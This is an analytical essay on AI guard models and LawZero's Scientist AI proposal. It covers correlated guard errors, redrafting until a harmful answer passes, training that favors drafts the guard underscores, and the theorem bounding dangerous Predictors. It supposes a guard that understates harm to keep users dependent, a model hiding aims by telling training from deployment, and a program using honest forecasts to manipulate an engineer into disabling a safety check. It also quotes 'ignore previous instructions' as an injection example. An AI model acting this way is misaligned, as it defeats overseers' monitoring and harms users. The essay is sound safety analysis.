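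A guard that works by a different method can also help. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested how well combinations of language-model judges and a set of 174 written rules, which match patterns in text, decided whether to allow actions proposed by AI agents, such as deleting a database. Of the 1,119 actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of these 560, and both missed the same 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and a judge together missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected from independent errors.

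A guard's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the judges. Adding more rules to a rule-based guard cut its miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that the judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the dangerous actions but caught a few that three judges had missed.

These results are less encouraging for a chatbot. The developers had revised the rules using many of the test cases, and on a separate collection from a field the rules didn't target, the rules missed 52.9%. Yang also didn't test the rules against attackers who adapted to them. Dangerous computer commands tend to have a fixed form, but the same advice about poison can be worded in many ways, so a list of patterns is likely to miss more of the dangerous advice.

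### How capable the guard needs to be

According to TRT World, Bengio said when he launched LawZero that a guard should be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. But companies often use smaller models as guards because they are cheaper and faster, as Anthropic did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The right choice depends on what the guard has to judge. Recognizing directions for making poison, as Anthropic's classifiers do, takes less knowledge than writing them. Predicting what will happen to a patient who follows a new treatment plan, as LawZero's guard would have to, may take as much knowledge as writing the plan.

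Mathematics is convenient for testing weak checkers because researchers know the correct answers. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, used GPT-4o mini to check solutions to school mathematics problems by Qwen models of increasing size. The checker accepted 12% of the smallest model's wrong solutions and 55% of those from a model 28 times as large, presumably because the larger model's mistakes were more convincing. The results come from single runs, with roughly 70 to 170 wrong solutions for each model, and the differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error.

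A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily mean that more errors get out, because better models make fewer errors. If the small model were wrong 60% of the time, a checker that missed 12% of its errors would release wrong solutions to about 7% of the problems. If the large model were wrong 10% of the time, a checker that missed 55% of its errors would release wrong solutions to 5.5%. The system would release slightly fewer wrong solutions, but the checker would block them on only 4.5% of the problems, down from about 53%.

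Stronger checkers missed far fewer errors. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of a mid-sized model's errors, while GPT-4.1 missed about 5%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected 46% of all solutions when only 39% were wrong. So it rejected about 15% of the correct ones, which would be very annoying in a chatbot.

*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found a similar gap in catching errors. On average, small open models missed errors in proofs 13.3 percentage points more often than leading models did, although their rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Some checkers repeated the flawed reasoning and approved it. Others silently repaired the proof and approved their own version. The second mistake would be dangerous in a guard for medical answers, because if the guard fills in a missing warning as it reads and approves the draft, the patient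 still gets the draft without the warning.

A more capable guard doesn't necessarily make different mistakes from the answering model, though. The probes in Karne's study read the answering model's own activations, so they had access to everything the model had worked out about the request. They still caught only 21% to 22% of the indirect requests that the model answered, and three of the four text guards caught more. The largest text guard, gpt-oss-safeguard with 120 billion parameters, caught the most of those requests, but it caught only 39% of the answered requests with direct wording, compared with 73% for WildGuard.

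Bengio's advice therefore has a drawback. A more capable guard will understand more of the dangers in an answer, but it may also share more of the answering model's errors. For example, a strong guard might miss 5% of harmful drafts overall but 40% of the harmful drafts that the answering model writes, while a weaker guard misses 20% of both. The weaker guard would then be safer for this model, at least until the company replaces it with another model. Developers can find out whether a guard has this problem by testing it on harmful answers from their own model, and they need to repeat the test whenever that model changes.

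A smaller model can also help to train a larger one. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 3 billion, in 12 pairings and on 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the small models' own accuracy was only 79.2%. The improvement was greatest where the two models had made different mistakes. This suggests that a company could use a small guard's labels to train a more capable guard. However, the small models had first been trained for each task and were more accurate than the larger models initially were, so the study doesn't show what happens when the labels come from a less accurate model.

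### Drafting until an answer passes

When a guard withholds a draft, the system could ask the answering model for another and keep trying until one passes. This gives the guard more chances to make a mistake. If it misses 1% of harmful drafts and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 harmful drafts gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Drafts written for the same question tend to be similar, so the guard's errors won't be fully independent. If they were completely dependent, the guard would miss every harmful draft for 1 question in 100 and catch every one for the rest. The chance of a harmful draft getting through would then be only 1%, but for that one question, the first harmful draft would get through.

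The danger also depends on how often the model writes a harmless draft. Let h be the share of drafts that are harmful, m the share of harmful drafts that the guard misses, and s the share of harmless drafts that it releases. If the system keeps drafting until something passes, the share of released answers that are harmful is

hm / (hm + (1 − h)s).

With m at 1% and s at 99.9%, the chance that the released answer is harmful is about 1% if half the drafts are harmful, and about 50% if 99% of them are. A system that gave up after one draft would release a harmful answer only about 1% of the time in the second case. Redrafting is therefore fairly safe for questions that often get harmless drafts, but very unsafe for questions that rarely do.

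More attempts don't improve these odds, because the guard's errors determine what share of the accepted drafts is bad. Rajput and colleagues cite a result by Stroebl and colleagues that repeated sampling can't reduce the error rate below a floor set by the checker's false acceptances. Limiting the number of attempts does help, because with at most five harmful drafts, the chance that one gets through falls from 63% to about 5%.

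A system that picks the draft with the lowest estimated risk also tends to pick one whose risk the guard has underestimated. Suppose ten drafts each have a 3% chance of causing harm, and the guard's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1%, 3% or 5%. The estimates are right on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten drafts gets an estimate of 1% is 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. With θ at 2%, a single draft would pass a third of the time, while the draft with the lowest estimate out of ten would nearly always pass, although it is no safer than the others.

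Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006, in work on how people choose between options with uncertain values. The option that looks best is often one whose value the decision-maker has overestimated. They recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing. A guard that accounted for the noise in its readings, and for the fact that all such drafts carry a 3% risk, would estimate 3% for every draft and release none of them.

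Calibrated scores already include this correction, so they stay accurate when a draft is picked for its low score. But calibration depends on the mix of drafts. If the answering model starts to write more drafts whose risk the guard underestimates, low-scoring drafts become more dangerous and the old calibration no longer holds.

Training can cause this change, even if the answering model has no intent to deceive. Bengio and colleagues left this loophole problem open in 2024. If developers reward the model for drafts that pass the guard, training will favor any draft that passes, including harmful answers to which the guard gives unusually low harm scores. Users who search for the guard's mistakes can have the same effect.

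Training on the guard's rejections is less risky but has a limit. Suppose an answering model gives 100 harmful answers in a test and the guard catches 90. Developers use those 90 to teach the model what to avoid, and it no longer gives any of them. It still gives the 10 that the guard missed, so the guard now misses every harmful answer the model gives, even though the guard hasn't changed.

Rajput and colleagues analyze this process mathematically. They find that the final error rate stays near the model's original error rate multiplied by the share of errors that the checker originally missed. Here, that is 10% of the original error rate. It can be lower if the lessons also correct some of the errors the checker missed. They confirmed the effect in a simulation but couldn't observe it in real language models, because their training made those models worse.

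In the experiment, the error rate calculated from the checker's own verdicts stayed at about 3%, while the true rate varied between 14% and 32%. A company relying on those verdicts could badly underestimate how often its system is wrong. To detect the gap, it needs to have a sample of the released answers examined by people or by a separate checker that played no part in training the model or choosing its drafts.

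## When the guard itself cannot be trusted

The mistakes described so far are unintentional, but a guard with aims of its own could understate harm whenever doing so served those aims. Suppose a company uses one model both to write a chatbot's replies and to score them, and training has left this model with a tendency to keep users talking. It drafts a reply telling a lonely user that her friends don't really understand her. An honest guard would estimate that the draft raises the log-odds of serious harm by 0.3, and with θ at 0.1 the program would withhold it. This model returns 0.02, so the program releases it. Lowering θ doesn't help, because the model can return a lower number. Nor does the cautious bound from 2024, which assumes that the guard calculates its estimates correctly.

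LawZero's design faces the same problem because the Predictor estimates the harm of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues call the danger implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified and may be unable to detect from the system's answers. They trace it to two standard steps in training language models, both of which the LawZero proposal replaces. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, from which it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. They then reward it for answers that people approve of, which encourages flattery and other ways of winning approval.

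### Learning from claims without imitating them

The labels on the Predictor's training data separate facts from claims. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else gets a label that records who said it, when and where. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society states on its website that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor has to explain why the society published this, and one very unlikely explanation is that the claim is true.

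A model trained this way could still learn only what people say. To prevent this, a second network, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record, and these must include the claim itself. For a review that calls a hotel noisy, it might propose "the hotel is noisy" and "the reviewer works for a competitor". The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and training favors probabilities that explain the data well. If 200 guests complain in four languages, one noisy hotel is a much simpler explanation than 200 separate grudges. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor facts about the world for this reason, but they present this as an assumption that needs testing.

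The assumption is weakest where nearly all the evidence is what people have said or written. If 200 textbooks repeat a mistake, then until somebody takes a measurement, the explanation that the claim is true fits about as well as the explanation that their authors copied each other. Medicine has many measurements, but there are far fewer of how months of conversation with a chatbot affect a lonely person, which the guard in the example has to judge.

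*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critical post on LessWrong about the 2025 proposal, objects that a system trained on human data can once again play a malicious character. The labels don't remove this ability. According to Bengio and colleagues, a good Predictor could still work out what an ordinary language model would write next, because it can estimate how a given text continues. But the labels should change how it answers factual questions. It should predict a swindler's lie when asked what the swindler would say about an investment, but give the real odds when asked whether the investment is sound. This difference would be valuable if the labels are right, but developers would have to label an enormous amount of text, probably with another model that makes its own mistakes.

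### No reward for what happens next

The second change is that training may not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior leads to a reward, so this rules it out if the reward depends on later events in the world. It also forbids choosing between saved versions of the Predictor by how accurate their forecasts were after release, because a version that made banks fail by forecasting their failure would look very accurate.

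The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Its training scores these forecasts by how well they match what the fixed data support, not by whether anyone would like the outcome. If people later record the effects of its answers, developers can add those records to the next Predictor's training data, but not to the current one's.

A company could break this rule without noticing if it withdrew a Predictor after a scandal, trained another, and repeated this until the complaints stopped. It would then have selected for Predictors whose harms nobody notices. This selection is fairly weak, though. If the company trains ten Predictors and keeps one, the chance that it keeps a dangerous one is at most ten times the chance that a single training run produces one, whatever the company selects for. Reinforcement learning makes a very large number of small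 selections in sequence, so it can favor a rare kind of model much more strongly.

The LessWrong post argues that a system that can't act will be a poor scientist. Data alone often can't show whether A causes B, B causes A, or something else causes both, and a learner finds out by acting. A commenter replied that simple assumptions help a lot, such as that causes usually come before effects. The author answered that such a system would only index what humans have written. That answer seems too pessimistic, because a randomized trial shows what a drug does no matter who ran it, and the Predictor could learn from many published trials. The objection is stronger where nobody has run an experiment, as with the effects of a new Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which a forecast changes the outcome, and adding the results to the training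 data.

### What a symmetry can rule out

Bengio and colleagues make the ban on rewarding consequences precise by expressing it as a symmetry. In their example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step. If the Predictor forecasts a 60% chance of a step up, the chance becomes 60%, and the same holds for any forecast between 25% and 75%. All these forecasts are equally accurate, so a Predictor could steer the number by choosing among them.

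If up and down are swapped everywhere, a neutral Predictor's forecasts should be swapped too, because nothing known before the forecasts distinguishes the two directions. If it leans toward "up" when the number is at 3, it must lean equally toward "down" at −3. A Predictor that steers the number to 5 breaks this rule because it leans toward "up" at both 3 and −3. One that steers the number to 0 obeys the rule, since swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged. The symmetry therefore excludes only some goals, as the paper acknowledges.

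Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry, but a half-trained network won't. They therefore require only that training treat mirror-image Predictors alike. Such training could still produce a Predictor that steers to 5, but it would be no more likely to do so than to produce one that steers to −5. They also say that the requirement is hard to test from outside, and that its exact relationship to the plain-language ban needs more study. To argue that training will seldom produce a harmful Predictor of any kind, they need to count the harmful Predictors.

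### Theorem 5.26

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small, partly random steps, so different runs produce different Predictors. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its answers, released through its own guard, raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, the limit for the whole deployment. Their main theorem bounds the chance that a training run produces a dangerous Predictor.

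The bound depends on the training loss, which measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the exact posterior and is zero for a perfect match. The derivation sorts all possible Predictors into bands of roughly equal loss and defines two quantities.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band, where the Predictors are randomly generated networks that have not been trained.

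C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training multiplies the dangerous share in any band.

Theorem 5.26 then says that at every step of training,

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose that no band has more than 1 dangerous Predictor in a million before training, and that training multiplies this share by at most 100. After training, no band has more than 1 in 10,000. The overall chance that the trained Predictor is dangerous is an average of the shares in the bands, weighted by how often training ends up in each. An average can't be higher than the highest value in it, so this chance is at most 1 in 10,000.

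Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows from its premise by algebra. The premise is that a finite C_bad exists and that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. If the number of bands is finite, the second condition guarantees the first, so the theorem would apply even if developers rewarded the Predictor for causing harm. C_bad might then be so large, say a million, that the theorem would set no limit below 100% on the chance of a dangerous Predictor.

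Any reassurance therefore depends entirely on C_bad and R_shell being small. We can argue that C_bad is small because training uses no signal about consequences, so it could favor dangerous Predictors only by accident, and that R_shell is small because serious harm requires a long series of errors in the same direction.

### Ten thousand errors

The mental-health chatbot illustrates the second argument. Suppose that H requires harm to 100 users, and that harming each of them takes 100 critical replies. The guard has to understate the risk of all 10,000 replies. If 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

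0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call the 1% illustrative and point out that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the result is this small only because the calculation treats the errors as independent. One neural network produces all 10,000 estimates with the same weights. If it has learned that praise never makes people dependent, it will understate the risk of every flattering reply to every user. The table shows how the share changes if the 10,000 errors come from fewer separate misjudgments, each present in 1% of Predictors.

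| Separate misjudgments behind the 10,000 errors | Share of Predictors with all of them |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 | 1 in 100 |

LawZero's design makes shared misjudgments more likely. It requires forecasts about the future to reuse the causal mechanisms that explain the past, which is sensible because the laws of nature stay the same after release. But if the Predictor has got a mechanism wrong, the error will affect every forecast that uses it.

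An appendix to the paper replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's errors on a million questions as an arrow in a million-dimensional space, with one dimension per question. All the arrows in a band have about the same length but point in different directions. If 10,000 of the questions are critical and the direction is random, about 1% of the total squared error falls on the critical questions. If harm requires 2%, the appendix's formula implies that the share of arrows reaching that level is at most e⁻¹⁹⁵⁷, or about 10⁻⁸⁵⁰.

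The errors of real networks don't point in random directions, so this figure is again an idealization. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the errors needed for harm hardly affect the loss. Errors about slow manipulation might have this property, since few records would contradict them.

The formula also has to allow for training that accidentally favors dangerous Predictors. This allowance is added to the exponent and, according to the paper, should grow with the number of critical errors. With 10,000 critical errors, an allowance of 0.2 for each would add 2,000, enough to cancel the −1,957. The paper's argument depends on the number of possible questions being astronomically larger than the number of critical ones. This helps if harm always requires 2% of the total error to fall on critical questions. But if harm requires only twice their usual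 share, the exponent stays near −1,930 however many other questions there are.

### Two numbers that nobody can calculate

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be calculated directly in practice. Sampling doesn't solve this because R_shell is about random networks, which almost certainly have a high loss. To learn about the low-loss bands, where a useful Predictor would be, researchers would have to generate random networks until some happened to model the world well. The paper suggests borrowing methods that physicists use to estimate how common rare states are, but doesn't apply them.

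Researchers could instead train many Predictors and look for dangerous ones. Finding several in a narrow band would refute a claim that they are rare there. But even if 300 runs produced no dangerous Predictor, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs with the same result, and each run could cost as much as training a leading AI model.

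The searchers would also need a reliable test for dangerous Predictors. If they had one, they could use it on the Predictor they planned to release. The theorem matters most when no such test exists, but then nobody can check its two numbers.

The paper makes a more practical proposal about C_bad. Training responds to quantities such as the size of a network's errors and the steepness of its loss. Researchers could define a mild stand-in for dangerous behavior, such as understating one harmless kind of risk, and check whether those quantities predict it among Predictors with the same loss. If they do, training could accidentally favor Predictors with that behavior. This test seems feasible on small models, but a good result for a mild stand-in might not apply to a serious harm.

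Bengio and colleagues also suggest that networks could start out giving about 50% for everything. This would be cautious for a guard that limits the plain probability of harm, since such a guard misses harm when its estimate is too low. But LawZero's guard compares the probability of H with and without the answer, so if both estimates are 50%, the increase is zero and the guard releases everything. An untrained Predictor's answers would do little harm because they would contain no information, but the same untrained guard would be useless for checking another model's answers.

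LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. The paper does not estimate that chance for any real system.

### What the system may know but not report

Suppose a network's internal activity reflects a user's growing dependence on the chatbot. To answer the guard's question, "Will this reply contribute to serious harm?", the network could use that information, or it could give the answer a typical psychologist would give after reading the conversation. If people supplied the training examples, the two answers will nearly always have agreed in training, so nobody can tell from training which way of answering the network has learned. The answers differ when the network has detected something the psychologist would miss.

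Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set out in a 2021 report. In notes to a podcast episode on Scientist AI, Wiblin explains that current models may represent the truth internally but answer as some persona would. Bengio wants people to be able to ask the model in ordinary language what it actually believes.

Separating facts from claims is meant to make this possible. "A psychologist would say that this user is fine" and "this user is fine" are different statements, and the guard estimates the probability of the second. Bengio and colleagues argue that the factual statement will keep its ordinary meaning because it has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements. However, "well-informed people would agree that this user is fine" would fit nearly all of the same evidence. The two readings differ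 only where well-informed people are wrong, and in many of those cases the data contain no correction.

The Explainer provides a further check. Before the Predictor estimates the harm from a reply, the Explainer might propose the statements "the user has stopped seeing her friends" and "the reply encourages this". The Predictor gives each a probability and uses these in its final estimate. If it gives both a high probability but still reports no risk, training penalizes the contradiction. People can also read the statements to see where the estimate came from.

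This makes it harder to hide a false step in the reasoning than to leave out a relevant one. If the Explainer never proposes that the user is becoming dependent, the estimated probability of harm can be far too low even though the remaining statements are consistent. A person reading them would have to notice the omission. Bengio and colleagues admit that they have only partly solved the problem, because a network may hold information that it can't put into words. They argue that their guarantee doesn't need a full solution, since hidden knowledge does serious harm only if it leads to the coordinated errors that their theorem covers. Their argument therefore still depends on C_bad and R_shell.

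### Goals inside a predictor

Training that rewards only accuracy can still produce a network that contains something like a planner. For example, being able to plan chess moves helps a network predict what a chess player will do. Researchers worry that such a planner, which they call an inner optimizer, might acquire a goal of its own and affect answers that have nothing to do with chess.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors makes no difference, because errors from an inner optimizer would have to form the same rare pattern as errors from ordinary inaccuracy, and nothing in training favors that pattern. But an inner optimizer is the clearest example of a single cause for 10,000 errors, since one goal would coordinate all of them. The estimate then depends on the proportion of accurate Predictors that contain such a goal, and multiplying the probabilities of single errors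 does not measure that proportion.

Training would penalize the errors, but perhaps only slightly. The paper requires harm questions to have a minimum weight in the loss, but if only one harm question in a million is critical, a Predictor could be badly wrong on all the critical ones with almost no effect on its average loss. It might also be able to tell real use from training. It keeps no memory between questions, but a question that mentions an event from after its training data ends is unlikely to come from training.

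Even so, LawZero's approach has an advantage. Training a model to get results in the world strengthens any goals about the world that help it get them. A Predictor is trained only to match fixed data, so a goal such as keeping its users lonely would not help it. The disagreement is therefore about how often a network that becomes good at predicting people also acquires goals by accident, which neither side has measured.

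The exact posterior could include a theory that a hidden schemer is behind some of the data. Bengio and colleagues point out that a Predictor can assign probability to this theory without being a schemer itself. Doing so should raise its estimates of the probability of harm, so its guard should withhold more answers.

### Agency from the surrounding software

An honest Predictor can also be part of a system that pursues goals. Suppose a program writes 100 versions of an email, uses the Predictor to find the one most likely to persuade an engineer to switch off a safety check, and sends it. The program manipulates the engineer even though every forecast is honest. A program could also repeatedly query the Predictor for what a skilled fraudster would write next and send the result to pensioners.

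Bengio and colleagues want any such agency to be in ordinary code with explicit rules that people can audit. The surrounding program may search the web or run calculations to make an answer more accurate. New documents must go through the same labeling as the training data before the Predictor reads them. If a trained component decides which tools to use, developers may reward it for reducing the Predictor's errors but not for effects in the world. These are good rules, and a program is easier to read than a network's weights. But the rules bind only people who choose to follow them, and the theorem doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor.

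The LessWrong post raises a related worry that Scientist AI, asked how to cure cancer, might honestly answer with a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to do the research. Training the Predictor to be honest doesn't prevent this, because the advice might be correct. The guard could withhold the answer if H covers the harm the agent might do and the guard can predict that harm. The designers would then have to decide whether a cure is worth the risk, which is the same problem as choosing any other threshold.

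### What the guarantee leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude one-off honest mistakes, human misuse and trick questions from their safety argument. A single wrong forecast about a drug can therefore kill a patient without making the Predictor dangerous by their definition.

Gaps in the evidence create a larger blind spot. The paper defines danger by the exact posterior, not by actual outcomes. If the data contain no sign that flattery harms lonely people, the exact posterior will underestimate the harm, and a Predictor that agrees with it will count as safe no matter how many users are harmed.

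The labels on the training data may still help with some of the excluded attacks. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor should receive them as a record that the page contains them, not as an order. Similarly, a false document planted in the training data is only evidence that somebody made a claim. The labels wouldn't stop an attacker who corrupted the labeling itself or a large part of the data.

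Somebody could also choose the data or the starting probabilities so that even the exact posterior led users toward harm. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has done this. That assumption is uncomfortable because governments or companies might want to influence the system, and even honest training on such data would reproduce the bias.

### A guard for the guard

The obvious remedy is a second guard that checks the first. In the 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a second instance of Scientist AI assesses the effects of the first one's answers. LawZero similarly describes Scientist AI as a generator whose ideas a neutral estimator must check.

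If the second instance is an exact copy, however, it adds almost no protection against a hidden aim. The Predictor keeps no memory, so the same network gives the same estimate for the same question, apart from any chance variation in the Explainer's proposals. The copies wouldn't need to communicate to cooperate. Rewording the question for one copy could help, since a large gap between the two estimates would be a warning, but a consistent aim could still skew both estimates in the same way.

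A separately trained Predictor is better. Suppose each training run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous Predictor. If the runs are independent, the chance that both are dangerous is 1 in 100 million. But if half of the risk comes from a flaw in the data or training method that would make every run dangerous, that chance is about 1 in 20,000, so the second Predictor only halves the risk, and a third would hardly reduce it further. Models from different companies already share many errors, and two Predictors with the same data and training objective could easily share more.

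Two dangerous Predictors might still have different aims. If either guard can block an answer, a harmful answer reaches the user only when both understate its risk, which is less likely if they understate different harms. But each additional guard adds needless refusals. Bengio and colleagues also leave open whether their guarantee holds when several Predictors interact.

Adding a check that doesn't share the Predictor's origins would probably help more. This could be human review of a sample of answers, or a simpler model that other developers trained to detect one narrow kind of harm. Such checks would miss subtle dangers that only a very capable system could foresee, but they might catch a capable guard giving a low score to something plainly harmful. That would be strong evidence that the guard can't be trusted.

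### Tests still to come

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It cites an early implementation of one ingredient from 2022, in which Deleu, Bengio and colleagues trained neural networks to sample possible causal structures in proportion to their posterior probability. The paper also suggests that language models might be able to tell when they are in training, which would make a hidden aim harder to find. As a sign of this, it cites a 2026 study by Fornasiere, Bengio and others, which found that the models can recognize certain kinds of noise added to their internal activity.

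TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that, at LawZero's launch in 2025, Bengio said the first goal was to demonstrate the method. He hoped this would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. The article also reports that LawZero would use open-source models to train its system.

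In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues say that the real Predictor should not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. They accept that experiments on one, with further training on labeled claims and facts, could still provide some evidence. They also propose comparing the probabilities a Predictor gives to pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they state a fact or report a claim. If it gave "the remedy works" and "the seller says the remedy works" the same probability, the labels would have failed to teach it the difference.

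That would test whether the Predictor keeps facts and claims apart, but not whether it would hide an aim. To test for hidden aims, researchers could train a small Predictor to understate one kind of harm, then ask a team that doesn't know which kind to identify it from the Predictor's answers and explanations. If the team usually failed, people would have little reason to rely on such explanations from a larger system.
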